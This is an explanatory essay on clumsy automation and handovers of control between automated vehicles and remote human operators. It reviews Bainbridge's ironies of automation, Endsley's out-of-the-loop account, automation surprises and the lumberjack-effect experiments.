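# Clumsy automation and the handover of control to remote operators

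## What remote operators do and what a handover involves

Clumsy automation reduces a person's workload when it is already light and increases it when it is heavy. The term comes from research on airliner cockpits in the 1980s. It now also applies to the work of remote operators, who monitor, advise or control a vehicle from outside it. Examples are the drone pilot at a ground station, the officer ashore who watches an uncrewed ship, and the agent who responds when a Waymo or Tesla robotaxi stops and needs help to continue. Software does most of the driving or flying, and the operator does the rest, often at short notice. A handover is the transfer of some or all of the control between a machine and a person, between two people, or between two control stations.

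### Clumsy automation in the cockpit

Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher at the University of Miami, spent three years studying crews at two US airlines that flew the Boeing 757. It was one of the first airliners with a "glass cockpit", in which screens replace dials and a flight management computer can fly a route that the pilots have typed in. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports that the pilots liked the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) credits Wiener's 1989 work with the term "clumsy automation", which means automation that helps during quiet stretches but adds burdens when workload, tempo or stakes are highest.

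The flight management computer shows how this happens. At cruise it follows stored targets for height, speed and course, and the pilots hardly need to touch it. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, point out that this suits a phase of flight in which plans rarely change. Near the airport, controllers constantly issue new heights and headings, and to keep the computer flying the aircraft, the pilots have to find the right display page, recall the right format and type in each change.

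One crew described the result in a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, reprinted in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (Wiener, 1993). A controller had told them to descend to 27,000 feet by a point 40 nautical miles before a radio beacon. The captain wanted to make the computer start the descent early by falsely entering that the anti-ice system would be on. The first officer wanted to move the target five miles closer. While they argued and typed, the aircraft kept flying level. They gave up, switched to simpler autopilot settings and descended at 6,000 feet a minute, but still crossed the point 250 to 500 feet too high.

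Many pilots deal with this by switching off the clever functions when things get busy, which they call "escaping" from the computer. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* describes how anaesthetists handled a similar problem with a new computer system in heart surgery operating rooms. According to Woods and colleagues, the system put the readings of several separate devices onto one screen with windows and menus, so the physicians had to manage the screen even when a patient was in trouble. They settled on one fixed layout and did the tasks the device required during quiet periods.

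Nobody really knows whether the glass cockpit added work overall, and Wiener, Chute and Moses (1999) left the question open in *Transition to Glass*. Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, lists workload as something that may go up or down, though crews did have less time to look out of the window near airports. In a simulator comparison of the older DC-9 with the MD-88, its glass-cockpit descendant, MD-88 pilots rated their workload as higher, but the difference was small and their errors were no more severe. I would not read much into the averages, because clumsiness depends on when the work falls. A machine can lower the average by removing an hour of easy watching and still be clumsy if it adds two frantic minutes before landing.

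 The averages settle little in any case.

### Monitoring, assistance and remote driving

Documents about remote vehicle operation use the same word for different jobs. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) classifies these jobs by where the operator's input enters the vehicle's software. The software has three stages, which are sensing (finding and identifying what is around the vehicle), planning (choosing a manoeuvre, a path and a speed) and acting (working the steering, throttle and brakes). If the operator's input enters at the sensing or planning stage, the operator is giving remote assistance and the software is still driving. If the input goes straight to the acting stage, the operator is driving.

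The equipment a remote operator uses doesn't determine whether the operator is assisting the car or driving it. Suppose a car stops because its software has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, and the operator turns a steering wheel to show that the car can carry straight on. If the software treats that movement as a hint about the shadow and then drives itself, the operator is assisting.

Shi and colleagues treat monitoring as part of both remote driving and remote assistance, because people cannot watch usefully without knowing what they are watching for. Many other authors list it as a third form of remote work. A remote driver has to monitor all the time, while an assistant may look away as long as the vehicle stays within its operational design domain, the conditions for which it was designed. But if an assistant tells the car that it can drive through an area its software had classified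 as blocked, the software may ignore a real object. The assistant then has to keep watching, because the car's collision avoidance is unreliable.

These terms fit drones less well. A drone pilot who types in a new waypoint and lets the autopilot fly there is giving input to the planning stage. On the road that would count as assistance, but the person is still the drone's pilot. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person carries out a task through a computer.

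### Levels of automation and their critics

The best-known way to describe how people and machines share a task also began with remote work. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a ten-step scale in a study of undersea vehicles that people controlled from a distance. In the simplified form that researchers now use, it runs:

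1. The computer offers no help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
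9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its own program calls for it.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

The usual scale of driving automation for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human drives or supervises throughout. At Level 3, the software drives under certain conditions and a person must take over when asked. A Level 4 system needs no such person under the conditions it was designed for. If it cannot continue, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. Level 5 would work wherever a human can drive. Remote operation matters most at Level 4, because a safe stop still leaves a car in the road with nobody at the wheel.

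Single numbers like these can mislead designers. In a talk included in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the engineer Mary Cummings complained that literal-minded students who hear of a "level five" set out to build one, when a single mission will involve several levels that vary with the task and the phase of flight. Pilots of the 757's successors, for example, switch between a stored route and hand-set targets within minutes.

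Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and others who work on human-machine teams go further. They object that a level divides the work between person and machine, while in practice each depends on the other within every task. For example, a robotaxi that proposes a path and waits for approval is at step 5 on the older scale. That number doesn't show whether the operator can see the object the path avoids, or can tell what the car will do if the object moves, and a designer has to get both right.

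Defenders of levels of automation, including the engineer Mica Endsley, reply that somebody still has to decide how much the machine does, and that researchers need a common measure to compare arrangements. This is a good reason to keep levels in experiments, where the same people can try the same task at level 4 and level 7, but a weak reason to design a control room around them.

### Situation awareness and workload

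Situation awareness, in Endsley's standard definition, has three parts: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. An operator may see a cyclist on the screen (perception), realise that the cyclist is looking for a gap (understanding) and expect a swerve to the left (anticipation). A remote operator builds this awareness from data sent over a network. The vehicle has to compress its sensor data to send them, and software at the operator's end unpacks the data and may alter them again for display.

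Workload is the demand of a person's tasks relative to the attention and time they have. It is hard to measure. *Toward the Definition and Measurement of the Mental Workload of Transport Pilots* (Sheridan and Simpson, 1979) reported on the first year of a project to find usable methods of measuring it, and ten years later the argument over glass cockpits still rested largely on pilots' own ratings.

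An operator with a low workload can still have little awareness of the situation, for example after watching an uneventful screen for three hours. The operator is then out of the loop, meaning they cannot readily take over because they have not been controlling the vehicle or following it closely. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation would leave people in this position.

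### One handover, step by step

Imagine a Level 4 robotaxi that meets roadworks at dusk. A worker is waving traffic through the opposite lane, the software cannot interpret the wave, and the car stops with its rear wheels on a tram track. A tram will arrive in 90 seconds. That is the time budget, the time available before harm. (The case and all its timings are invented.)

The car sends an alert that says "path blocked" but doesn't mention the tram track. The operator is busy with another car and notices the alert after 15 seconds. Connecting to the cameras takes 5 more. The operator then needs 25 seconds to understand the scene, and spends most of them looking at the roadworks in front before checking the rear camera and seeing the rails. Drawing a path for the software to follow might also have worked, but the operator decides to drive, which takes another 10 seconds to settle. The takeover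 time, the time a person needs to resume control, is therefore 55 seconds, which leaves 35 to move the car before the tram arrives. If the other car had kept the operator busy for 40 seconds longer, the tram would have arrived before the operator took control.

That would be a timing error, like the late descent in the glass-cockpit version of the 757 example. Operators can also act too soon. An operator who skips the rear camera and the worker's signals might save 20 seconds but drive into oncoming traffic. Latency makes both mistakes easier to make. It is the delay between an event at the vehicle and its appearance on the screen, or between a command and its effect.

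When operators act, they can make errors of execution, meaning a wrong input or a right input in the wrong mode. In an incident that Wiener and colleagues reprint, a pilot in training was cleared to descend to 24,000 feet but set 10,000 by mistake. Both pilots then turned to programming the descent into the computer, and they were passing 22,000 feet when the controller asked for their altitude. Mode errors are harder to spot. In a crew's report in Wiener, a captain on an approach to Atlanta turned a knob to preset a heading and pushed it in slightly, which switched the autopilot from following the runway's radio beam to holding a heading. The aircraft drifted towards the parallel approach path. Our robotaxi operator could make a similar mistake by pressing the accelerator before the software has released control.

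Sometimes the mode changes by itself. When Sarter and Woods asked Boeing 737-300 pilots to describe times when the computer had surprised them, 28 of the reports concerned mode changes the pilots had not commanded. Another 54 concerned entries the computer rejected, often while the crew was short of time. Only 135 of 887 pilots replied, and the survey asked for surprises, so the reports show what goes wrong but are weak evidence of how often it happens.

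The operator must next confirm who has control, and a wrong, ambiguous or missing message can cause confusion at this step. Wiener attributes a 1972 runway collision at Chicago's O'Hare airport to a single word that the tower left out. In a control room, two operators might each believe that the other has the car. When a machine has to inform a person, the more common problem is that it gives no message at all. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blames poor feedback for many of the difficulties that others attribute to too much automation. In one of Norman's cases, a Boeing 747 slowly lost power in one engine, and the autopilot compensated so smoothly that the crew had no idea anything was wrong.

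A single event can involve all three kinds of error. The robotaxi's incomplete alert could make the operator discover the rails late, and the operator could then rush and give the wrong input. Woods and colleagues insist that "error" should be where an investigation starts, and the labels are most useful as starting points that identify the step at which something went wrong.

Once the car is past the roadworks, the operator hands control back to its software. The car has to be somewhere the software can manage, the software has to accept control, and the operator has to see that it has accepted before turning to the next request. If the operator returns control while the car is still among the cones, the car will probably stop again, and the sequence will have to be repeated in less time, with a tram behind the car.

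## Theories of why people take over badly after automation

In the tram example, the operator needed 55 seconds to take control, including 25 to work out what the cameras showed. Psychologists began explaining delays of this kind long before taxis could be driven remotely. They mostly studied industrial plants and airliners, where the person who takes over has been sitting next to the controls all along, so their theories fit some remote operators much better than others.

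### Bainbridge's ironies

Most later work draws on *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial process control. Bainbridge argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more its success may depend on the operator.

Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", not chosen to suit people's abilities. These are to watch the automation and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

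Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and the output swings around the target. Skill fades without use, especially the judgement of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years watching has probably lost some of it and may perform like a novice. If the plant then responds oddly, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment was wrong. The plant probably is faulty, because that is why someone had to take over, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

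Taking over also requires long-term knowledge of how the process behaves. People acquire this knowledge by acting and seeing the results, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills. Most robotaxi agents have driven cars for years, but few have driven one through a screen.

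The other kind is knowledge of what the process is doing now, which Bainbridge calls working storage. It consists of predictions and decisions that the operator has worked out from the readings for later use, and it takes time to build up. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas an agent who connects to a stopped car has only seconds to do so.

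Bainbridge considers monitoring close to impossible, citing studies by the psychologist Norman Mackworth to argue that people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Mackworth's volunteers watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps, which is duller than watching most operators' screens, so the half-hour figure may not apply exactly to operators. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018), Bill Kaliardos of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pointed out that whether a system is about to fail often depends on outside conditions, such as ice on the road, which its software may have no way to assess.

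Engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person and takes more into account. The person monitoring it therefore cannot check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge did not think that all automation leads to this trap. If shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the system should shut itself down. If a failure develops within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Frequent alarms also keep operators in practice. The hard cases are processes that cannot simply stop, so someone must stabilise them. Bainbridge's example is an aircraft in the air, so the argument also applies to drones. A Level 4 robotaxi can stop, but the tram example shows that stopping can still cause problems.

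The paper's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the most highly trained operators. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) says that people seemed to expect spending on automation to save money on training, but research kept finding that pilots had more to learn. At the National Academies workshop, Kathy Abbott, also of the FAA, said that the US Navy had tried to automate its littoral combat ships and ended up needing more sailors than planned, and more senior ones.

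Woods and Sarter also explain why clumsy automation adds work at the worst time. By their "escalation principle", the more trouble a process is in, the more information people have to gather, discuss and act on, and dealing with the computer adds to that work. If Bainbridge is right, they are also out of practice.

### Endsley's account of being out of the loop

Bainbridge considered the whole job that automation leaves to people. Mica Endsley asks more narrowly why people who have been watching a system often don't know what it is doing. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divide the out-of-the-loop problem into loss of skill and loss of situation awareness, and give three causes for the loss of situation awareness.

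The first cause is weaker vigilance. People watch less carefully when nothing happens, and they become complacent when they trust the machine.

The second theory is passive processing. A drone pilot who chooses a route has to predict where it will take the aircraft, and then sees whether the prediction was right. When the software chooses the route, the pilot can watch every step without predicting anything.

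The third cause is a change in feedback. When an autopilot holds a plane steady, for example, the pilot doesn't feel the change in the controls that would be a sign of ice building up on the wings.

In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Esin Kiris, people with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after an automated navigation aid failed, and passive processing was the most likely reason. If that holds for remote operators, an alarm will not be enough, because it can bring a distracted person's eyes back to the screen without supplying the understanding they would have gained by making the decisions themselves. NASA lecture slides make a similar distinction between failing to notice that something is wrong and failing to understand what it is.

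Passive processing may also affect how well people learn. Bainbridge cites memory research which found that people remember material better if they had to think about its meaning, and wonders whether a display can be too easy to read. Operators might respond quickly with such a display in routine conditions but learn too little from it to cope when something unusual happens.

### The reliability paradox

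Endsley concludes from these mechanisms that as engineers add automation to a system and make it more reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when they have to. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls this the automation conundrum. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, lists boredom, complacency and excessive trust as problems that get worse as automation improves.

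The conundrum combines two changes that can happen separately. The machine takes on more tasks, which should make the operator more passive, and it fails less often, which should make the operator more complacent and less practised. If a robotaxi company halves the number of times its cars get stuck without changing what its agents do on each call, only the second change has happened.

Even if the conundrum is true, better automation may still be safer. The number of takeovers that end badly is the number of emergencies multiplied by the share of takeovers that fail. In an invented example, a fleet has 10 emergencies per million miles and operators fail in 10% of them, so one takeover per million miles ends badly. Engineers then halve the emergencies, but operators lose practice and fail in 30% of those that remain, which raises the rate to 1.5 per million miles. If the engineers instead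 cut emergencies to one per million miles, the rate would be no higher than at the start even if operators failed every time.

Better automation does harm only if the failure rate of takeovers rises by a larger factor than the number of emergencies falls. Because the failure rate cannot go above 100%, the paradox is most dangerous when automation gets moderately better. The remaining emergencies will probably be harder than average, since engineers tend to solve the easy ones first. If the remaining emergencies are also more severe, a simple count of bad outcomes will make the new system look better than it is.

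Accident statistics leave out the many emergencies that people prevent, so they are an incomplete measure of how people perform. Kaliardos, Holbrook and Hobbs (2024), in *Identifying Human Factors Research for Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Advanced Air Mobility*, report that airline pilots deal with aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights, which is over 157,000 times as often as human error plays a part in an accident. This ratio overstates how many accidents pilots prevent, since many malfunctions are minor and would not have caused a crash. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's argument, arguing that engineers usually treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove, although training, procedures and automation would seldom work unless people adapted them to circumstances.

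The 20% figure also counts a little against the paradox. Airliners are among the most reliable automated machines, yet their crews step in regularly and nearly always succeed. Bainbridge's exception for frequent alarms may explain why, because a pilot who handles a malfunction on one flight in five gets plenty of practice. Remote operators of a very reliable fleet might not get as much practice.

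### Automation surprises and mode awareness

Even an alert, skilled and fully involved operator can get into trouble. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings described such cases in 1997 as automation surprises, in which the machine does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. A common cause is poor mode awareness, meaning the operator does not know which mode the machine is in or what it will do next. SA Technologies lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example. The same knob controlled both descent angle and descent rate, and the crew may have meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees but instead set a rate of 3,300 feet a minute.

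According to Woods and Sarter, a surprise begins well before the operator notices anything wrong. The operator makes a wrong entry, or the machine changes mode because of its own logic or a sensor reading, and from then on the operator is mistaken about what the machine will do. Crews generally discover this when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have started to descend, rather than from their displays. By then there may be too little time to recover.

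Woods and Sarter found the risk highest when three conditions coincide:

- The machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction.
- The operator has an incomplete understanding of how it works.
- The machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it, as the autopilot did in the Boeing 747 that Norman describes. Bainbridge had warned about this in 1983 and wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

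In this theory, the problem lies in how the person and machine coordinate, so a more attentive operator would only partly solve it. Woods and Sarter complain that designers often respond to reports of a surprise by saying the system "performed as designed". Even when that is true, the design itself may have misled the crew.

Most automation surprises end harmlessly because experienced crews catch them. In the rare accidents that Woods and Sarter call "going sour", a small problem grows through a series of misjudgements, each of which someone could have corrected. They warn that these accidents seem baffling to reviewers who already know the outcome. Hindsight also makes it easy to find an automation surprise in almost any accident report, so accidents that fit the theory are weak evidence for it.

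### What distance changes

Pilots on board can hear an engine go quiet and feel vibration, turbulence and acceleration without looking at a display. A remote pilot gets none of these cues unless the system transmits them. Kaliardos and colleagues point out that US regulations require a clear view from the cockpit but may never mention these other cues, because designers could assume that every pilot had them. Researchers have not fully catalogued the cues, so it is unclear how much losing them reduces safety. Showing them all on a screen would add to the pilot's already heavy visual workload.

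Remote operators also have a worse view. Endsley told the National Academies workshop that drone pilots see through a narrow field of view, often with poor imagery, and that the camera may not point in the direction of flight. Pilots then struggle to work out where the aircraft is and which way it is facing. Holly Yanco and Jill Drury saw the same problem at a robot rescue competition in 2002. An operator turned a robot's camera to one side to inspect something, forgot to turn it back, and drove the robot into the crowd, believing the camera was facing forward.

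These losses matter most for automation surprises. Crews usually notice a wrong mode from the way the aircraft moves, but a remote operator can't feel that movement and has to judge it from delayed video. If the displays don't show the mode clearly, the operator is also missing many of the motion cues that would reveal the error.

Latency makes the loss of manual skill a bigger problem. Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator has to wait for the result of each adjustment before making the next, whereas an expert can act on a prediction. Delayed feedback slows the out-of-practice operator further and makes prediction harder to learn. On many drones, engineers have dealt with this by removing manual control. According to Kaliardos and colleagues, a remote pilot may only be able to send instructions to an autopilot, rather than set the bank angle directly. The pilot of such an aircraft relies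 less on hand-flying skill and more on knowledge of its modes.

Delay also interferes with speech. FAA policy requires the average one-way delay between pilots and controllers to stay below 250 milliseconds, and research on telephone calls has found that longer delays disrupt conversation. On a satellite link, a drone pilot may hear a gap on a busy frequency and talk over someone who has already begun.

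If the link fails completely, the aircraft waits for a set time and then carries out a stored manoeuvre, such as flying to a chosen point. The wait keeps it from reacting to every brief dropout. But if the pilot has forgotten how long the wait lasts or which manoeuvre follows, the situation meets all the conditions for an automation surprise.

Remote control also allows an operator to join partway through. Long drone flights are often handed over between control stations, sometimes several times. Kaliardos and colleagues describe a "make before break" handover, in which the new station connects its controls before the old one disconnects, and a "break before make" handover, which leaves a gap when neither station can command the aircraft. In some handovers, the new pilot receives the aircraft's data beforehand and can study the situation first, much as Bainbridge's plant operators did when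 they came in early. An agent who responds to a stopped robotaxi has usually had no chance to study the situation beforehand.

Remote operators also have some advantages. They may have cameras on every side, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), warnings from other cars in the fleet and a replay of the last half minute. Of these, a driver on board has only the view. But each source takes time to check, and the operator may have very little time.

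### Leaving the loop and never having been in it

Bainbridge and Endsley mainly describe people who lose something they had, such as a pilot who gradually loses track of the situation while supervising one drone for three hours. An agent who connects to a stopped robotaxi never knew the situation in the first place. Both are out of the loop, but only some of the theories apply to both.

| | Pilot who has watched one drone for three hours | Agent who connects to a stopped car |
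|---|---|---|
| Attention | Has probably faded | Fresh for this car, perhaps tired from earlier calls |
| Trust | High after three quiet hours | Depends on experience with the rest of the fleet |
| Knowledge of the last few minutes | Partial and possibly out of date | None without a replay |
| Control skills | Fade without practice | Fade without practice |
| Sound, motion and touch | Missing | Missing |

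The agent has to build situation awareness from nothing, so "loss of situation awareness" describes the agent's difficulty poorly. Weak vigilance before the call contributes little to the problem. Passive processing can still cause trouble once the call begins, for instance if the agent approves the software's proposed path without working out whether it is safe.

Starting with no knowledge of the situation might help agents in one respect, because they know that they don't yet understand it. A pilot who has lost track may still trust an outdated understanding and interpret new information to fit it. However, agents who handle dozens of similar stops a day may start to assume that each new one is like the last, and then they also have a mistaken understanding to correct.

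The distinction matters in practice because many companies plan as though a remote operator were a safety driver working from an office. Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, criticise this assumption, arguing that the remote task is fundamentally different from driving on board. Their criticism is fair for an agent who joins after a car has stopped, but less convincing for someone who continuously watches a single moving vehicle, because that job resembles a safety driver's with worse information.

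### Predictions that evidence could refute

Explaining a poor takeover by poor awareness is circular if the only evidence of poor awareness is the takeover itself. Researchers have to measure awareness separately, for example by pausing a simulation and asking the participant what is behind the car.

If Bainbridge's claim about skill is right, operators who regularly take manual control should perform better in an emergency than equally experienced operators who only watch. If they do no better, fading skill is not the main problem. If the claim about working storage is right, a minute of preparation should improve an operator's first decision more than ten seconds would. It would count against this claim if the extra 50 seconds made no difference in complicated scenes.

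According to the passive processing theory, being alert is not enough to take over well. Researchers could test this by comparing people who choose each manoeuvre with equally alert people who approve the computer's choices, and then making the computer fail. If the theory is right, the people who had been choosing should recover faster. If a loud alarm removed the whole difference, vigilance would be the better explanation.

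To test the reliability paradox, an experimenter would have to keep the operator's tasks the same and change only how often the automation fails. If the paradox holds, takeovers should get worse as failures become rarer. That result alone would not show that they get worse quickly enough to cancel the benefit of having fewer failures.

The theory of automation surprise predicts that operators who can see the machine's next mode on a display will notice when it differs from what they expect, before the vehicle makes a wrong move. The argument about missing senses predicts that giving remote operators sound and motion will improve their takeovers, at least for faults that a person on board would hear or feel. Both explanations would be refuted if these additions changed only how operators rated their own confidence.

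The vigilance and working storage theories lead to opposite predictions when one operator has watched a car for an hour and another connects only when it stops. If working storage matters more, the first operator should take over better because they know what happened in the preceding minutes. If vigilance matters more, the second should do better because an hour of dull watching does more harm than not knowing what just happened. In that case, a company would have little reason to pay someone to watch a car that rarely needs help.

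## Experiments on taking back control

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tested theories of poor takeovers with one basic design. Participants do a task with a computer's help, and the amount of help differs between conditions. The automation works properly for a while, then the experimenters make it fail, and the participants have to carry on by hand.

Routine performance is how well the person and the computer do together while the computer is working. Return-to-manual performance is how well the person does alone after the computer fails. The theories are mostly about return-to-manual performance, but many experimenters measured only routine performance.

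### Navigation aids and robot arms

In Endsley and Kiris's 1995 navigation experiment, students used an expert system, a program that gives the kind of advice a human specialist might, and the system then failed. The conditions differed in how much of the decision the students kept for themselves. Those who had given up more of it were slower and less aware of the situation, and they did not report a lower workload.

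Four years later, Endsley and David Kaber used a task in which the situation kept changing while participants worked on it. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), more automation went with better routine performance but higher workload. It also went with better awareness, whereas automation had reduced awareness in the earlier experiment. More automation made almost no consistent difference to performance after a failure.

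In 2000, Kaber, Onal and Endsley studied the question with students who controlled robot arms from a distance. As the computer took on more of the work, the students' workload and awareness fell, and their routine performance tended to improve. When the automation failed and the students had to control the arm themselves, they did best if they had been working at an intermediate level of automation.

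Passive processing alone doesn't explain that peak in the middle, because it predicts that recovery gets steadily worse with each step up in automation. One possible explanation is that people at the lowest levels were active but so overloaded that they had little attention left for the wider situation. If so, giving remote operators more to do keeps them involved only until the work overloads them.

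In a later robot-arm experiment, Li, Wickens and colleagues varied which stage of the task the computer supported and compared routine scenarios with ones in which something went wrong. As automation increased, routine performance steadily improved and workload fell, but participants' awareness steadily declined. This trade-off was clearer than in any of the other experiments that researchers later pooled with this one.

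### The lumberjack effect

Christopher Wickens, Linda Onnasch and colleagues argue in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that more automation improves performance while it works but makes things worse when it fails. They describe this trade-off with a saying about trees, "the higher they are, the harder they fall." Their evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published in 2014.

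To define what counts as more automation, they divided a task into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system had a higher degree of automation if it did more within a stage or if it also helped with a later one. For example, a program that recommends a treatment has a higher degree of automation than one that only makes a diagnosis.

Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the researchers worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and then by results, and gave tied ranks to any conditions that did not differ significantly. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is +1 if results improve with every step up in automation and −1 if they worsen with every step. In an experiment without ties in its levels of automation, the calculation is

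τ = (A − D) / √(P × U)

where A is the number of pairs of conditions that the two rankings put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, P is the number of all pairs, and U is the number of pairs whose results are not tied.

Suppose an experiment has three levels of automation, and the highest produces better results than the other two, which are tied. There are three pairs. Two agree, none disagrees and one is tied, so τ = 2 / √(3 × 2), or about 0.82. These were the averages across the experiments:

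| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is the most secure of these findings. The drop in performance after a breakdown is weaker, but chance alone would produce a drop this strong only about 3% of the time. The comparison within experiments is more persuasive. In eight of the nine experiments that measured both kinds of performance, automation was more favourably related to routine performance than to performance after a breakdown. In the ninth, it was not related to either.

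The effect of automation on workload is less consistent than the average suggests. Automation clearly reduced workload in six experiments, made no detectable difference in four, and clearly increased it in two. The increase in those two is the kind of result we would expect from clumsy automation in a laboratory.

The ranking method can miss a real advantage for intermediate automation, which matters for Kaber's robot arms. If people recover best after the middle one of three levels and equally badly after the other two, one pair of levels agrees, one disagrees and tau is zero. The meta-analysis concluded that no degree of automation is clearly the best compromise, but its statistic was poorly suited to finding one. The method also treats delays of half a second and ten seconds as equal if both are statistically significant.

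The awareness figure has a different weakness, because only some of the experiments measured awareness directly, by asking participants about the situation. In others, the researchers inferred poor awareness from mistakes such as following wrong advice from the computer, so blaming those mistakes on poor awareness is circular.

Onnasch and colleagues then looked at six experiments in which automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The average correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with return-to-manual performance fell to −0.90. This fits passive processing well, since choosing is the mental work that automation removes at that step. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The −0.90 figure is a good reason to run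 more such experiments, but two related studies are not much of a basis for a design rule.

A remote agent who tells a robotaxi that an obstacle is only a shadow, or draws a path around it, is still interpreting the scene or choosing what to do. An agent who only approves a path that the car has proposed leaves the choice to the car and, if the boundary is real, can be expected to be less ready to respond when the car gets it wrong.

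The experiments varied how much the automation did and not how often it failed, so the meta-analysis tests only half of Endsley's automation conundrum.

### Nuclear crews who did not fit the pattern

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic simulators of nuclear control rooms, doubted that results from students with a few hours of training would hold for professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they examined the other four experiments.

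The exceptions gave the lumberjack effect little support. Airline pilots in a full flight simulator did better with more automation, but the experimenters did not measure what happened after a breakdown. Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure, including performance after a breakdown. Military personnel who planned routes for drones, a task outside their expertise, did worse in routine work as automation increased, and their awareness did not change. Active-duty personnel doing a futuristic drone-control task showed no effect on routine performance or awareness.

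These four experiments are thin evidence on either side. Only the one with air traffic controllers measured how professionals coped without the automation, so the other three could not have shown the fall that the theory predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the meta-analysis does not establish the effect in complex workplaces, but the exceptions do not rule it out.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, a working copy of a whole control room. A computerised system helped the crews run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. The experimenters compared three degrees of automation with doing the procedures by hand.

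The crews' awareness rose as automation increased, contrary to the lumberjack effect. Their workload did not fall, and more automation did not make them worse at dealing with failures. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their theory, mainly because the failures were in the plant, not in the automation. In the failure scenarios, a valve would not close, but the computerised procedures kept working. Working procedures should help a crew find a broken valve, and more capable automation might help more. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself becomes unavailable or gives bad advice.

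Wickens and colleagues also objected to the experiment's measure of awareness, which had the crews judge how important various plant readings were in the current situation. They argued that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and that the judgements may partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. They would have preferred a method such as Endsley's, which tests what operators know about the current state of the system.

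The experiment had only eight crews in each condition, so it could easily have missed a real difference in how they handled failures. The small sample is a weaker objection to the finding on awareness. In their 2018 paper, Jamieson and Skraaning reported a large improvement in awareness in an early result from what appears to be the same experiment. A small sample is a less plausible explanation for a large effect in the opposite direction than for finding no effect, so the argument about awareness depends mostly on whether awareness was measured well.

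The crews' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect, as they reported worse problems with being out of the loop when there was more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the crews' performance had not suffered. Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more weight because they were more directly relevant to the research question than anything else in the study. Operators can misjudge their own readiness, but reports from experienced crews that they feel out of the loop at least justify a follow-up experiment.

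The two sides' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. In the student experiments the automation stopped, while in the nuclear experiment it kept working and the fault was elsewhere. The nuclear crews also had years of plant knowledge, so they may have used the attention that automation freed to think about the plant itself. Students who had just learned a task had less to think about once the computer was doing it. Jamieson and Skraaning go further than this. They believe that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and that adding more levels and stages to the theory will not fix it.

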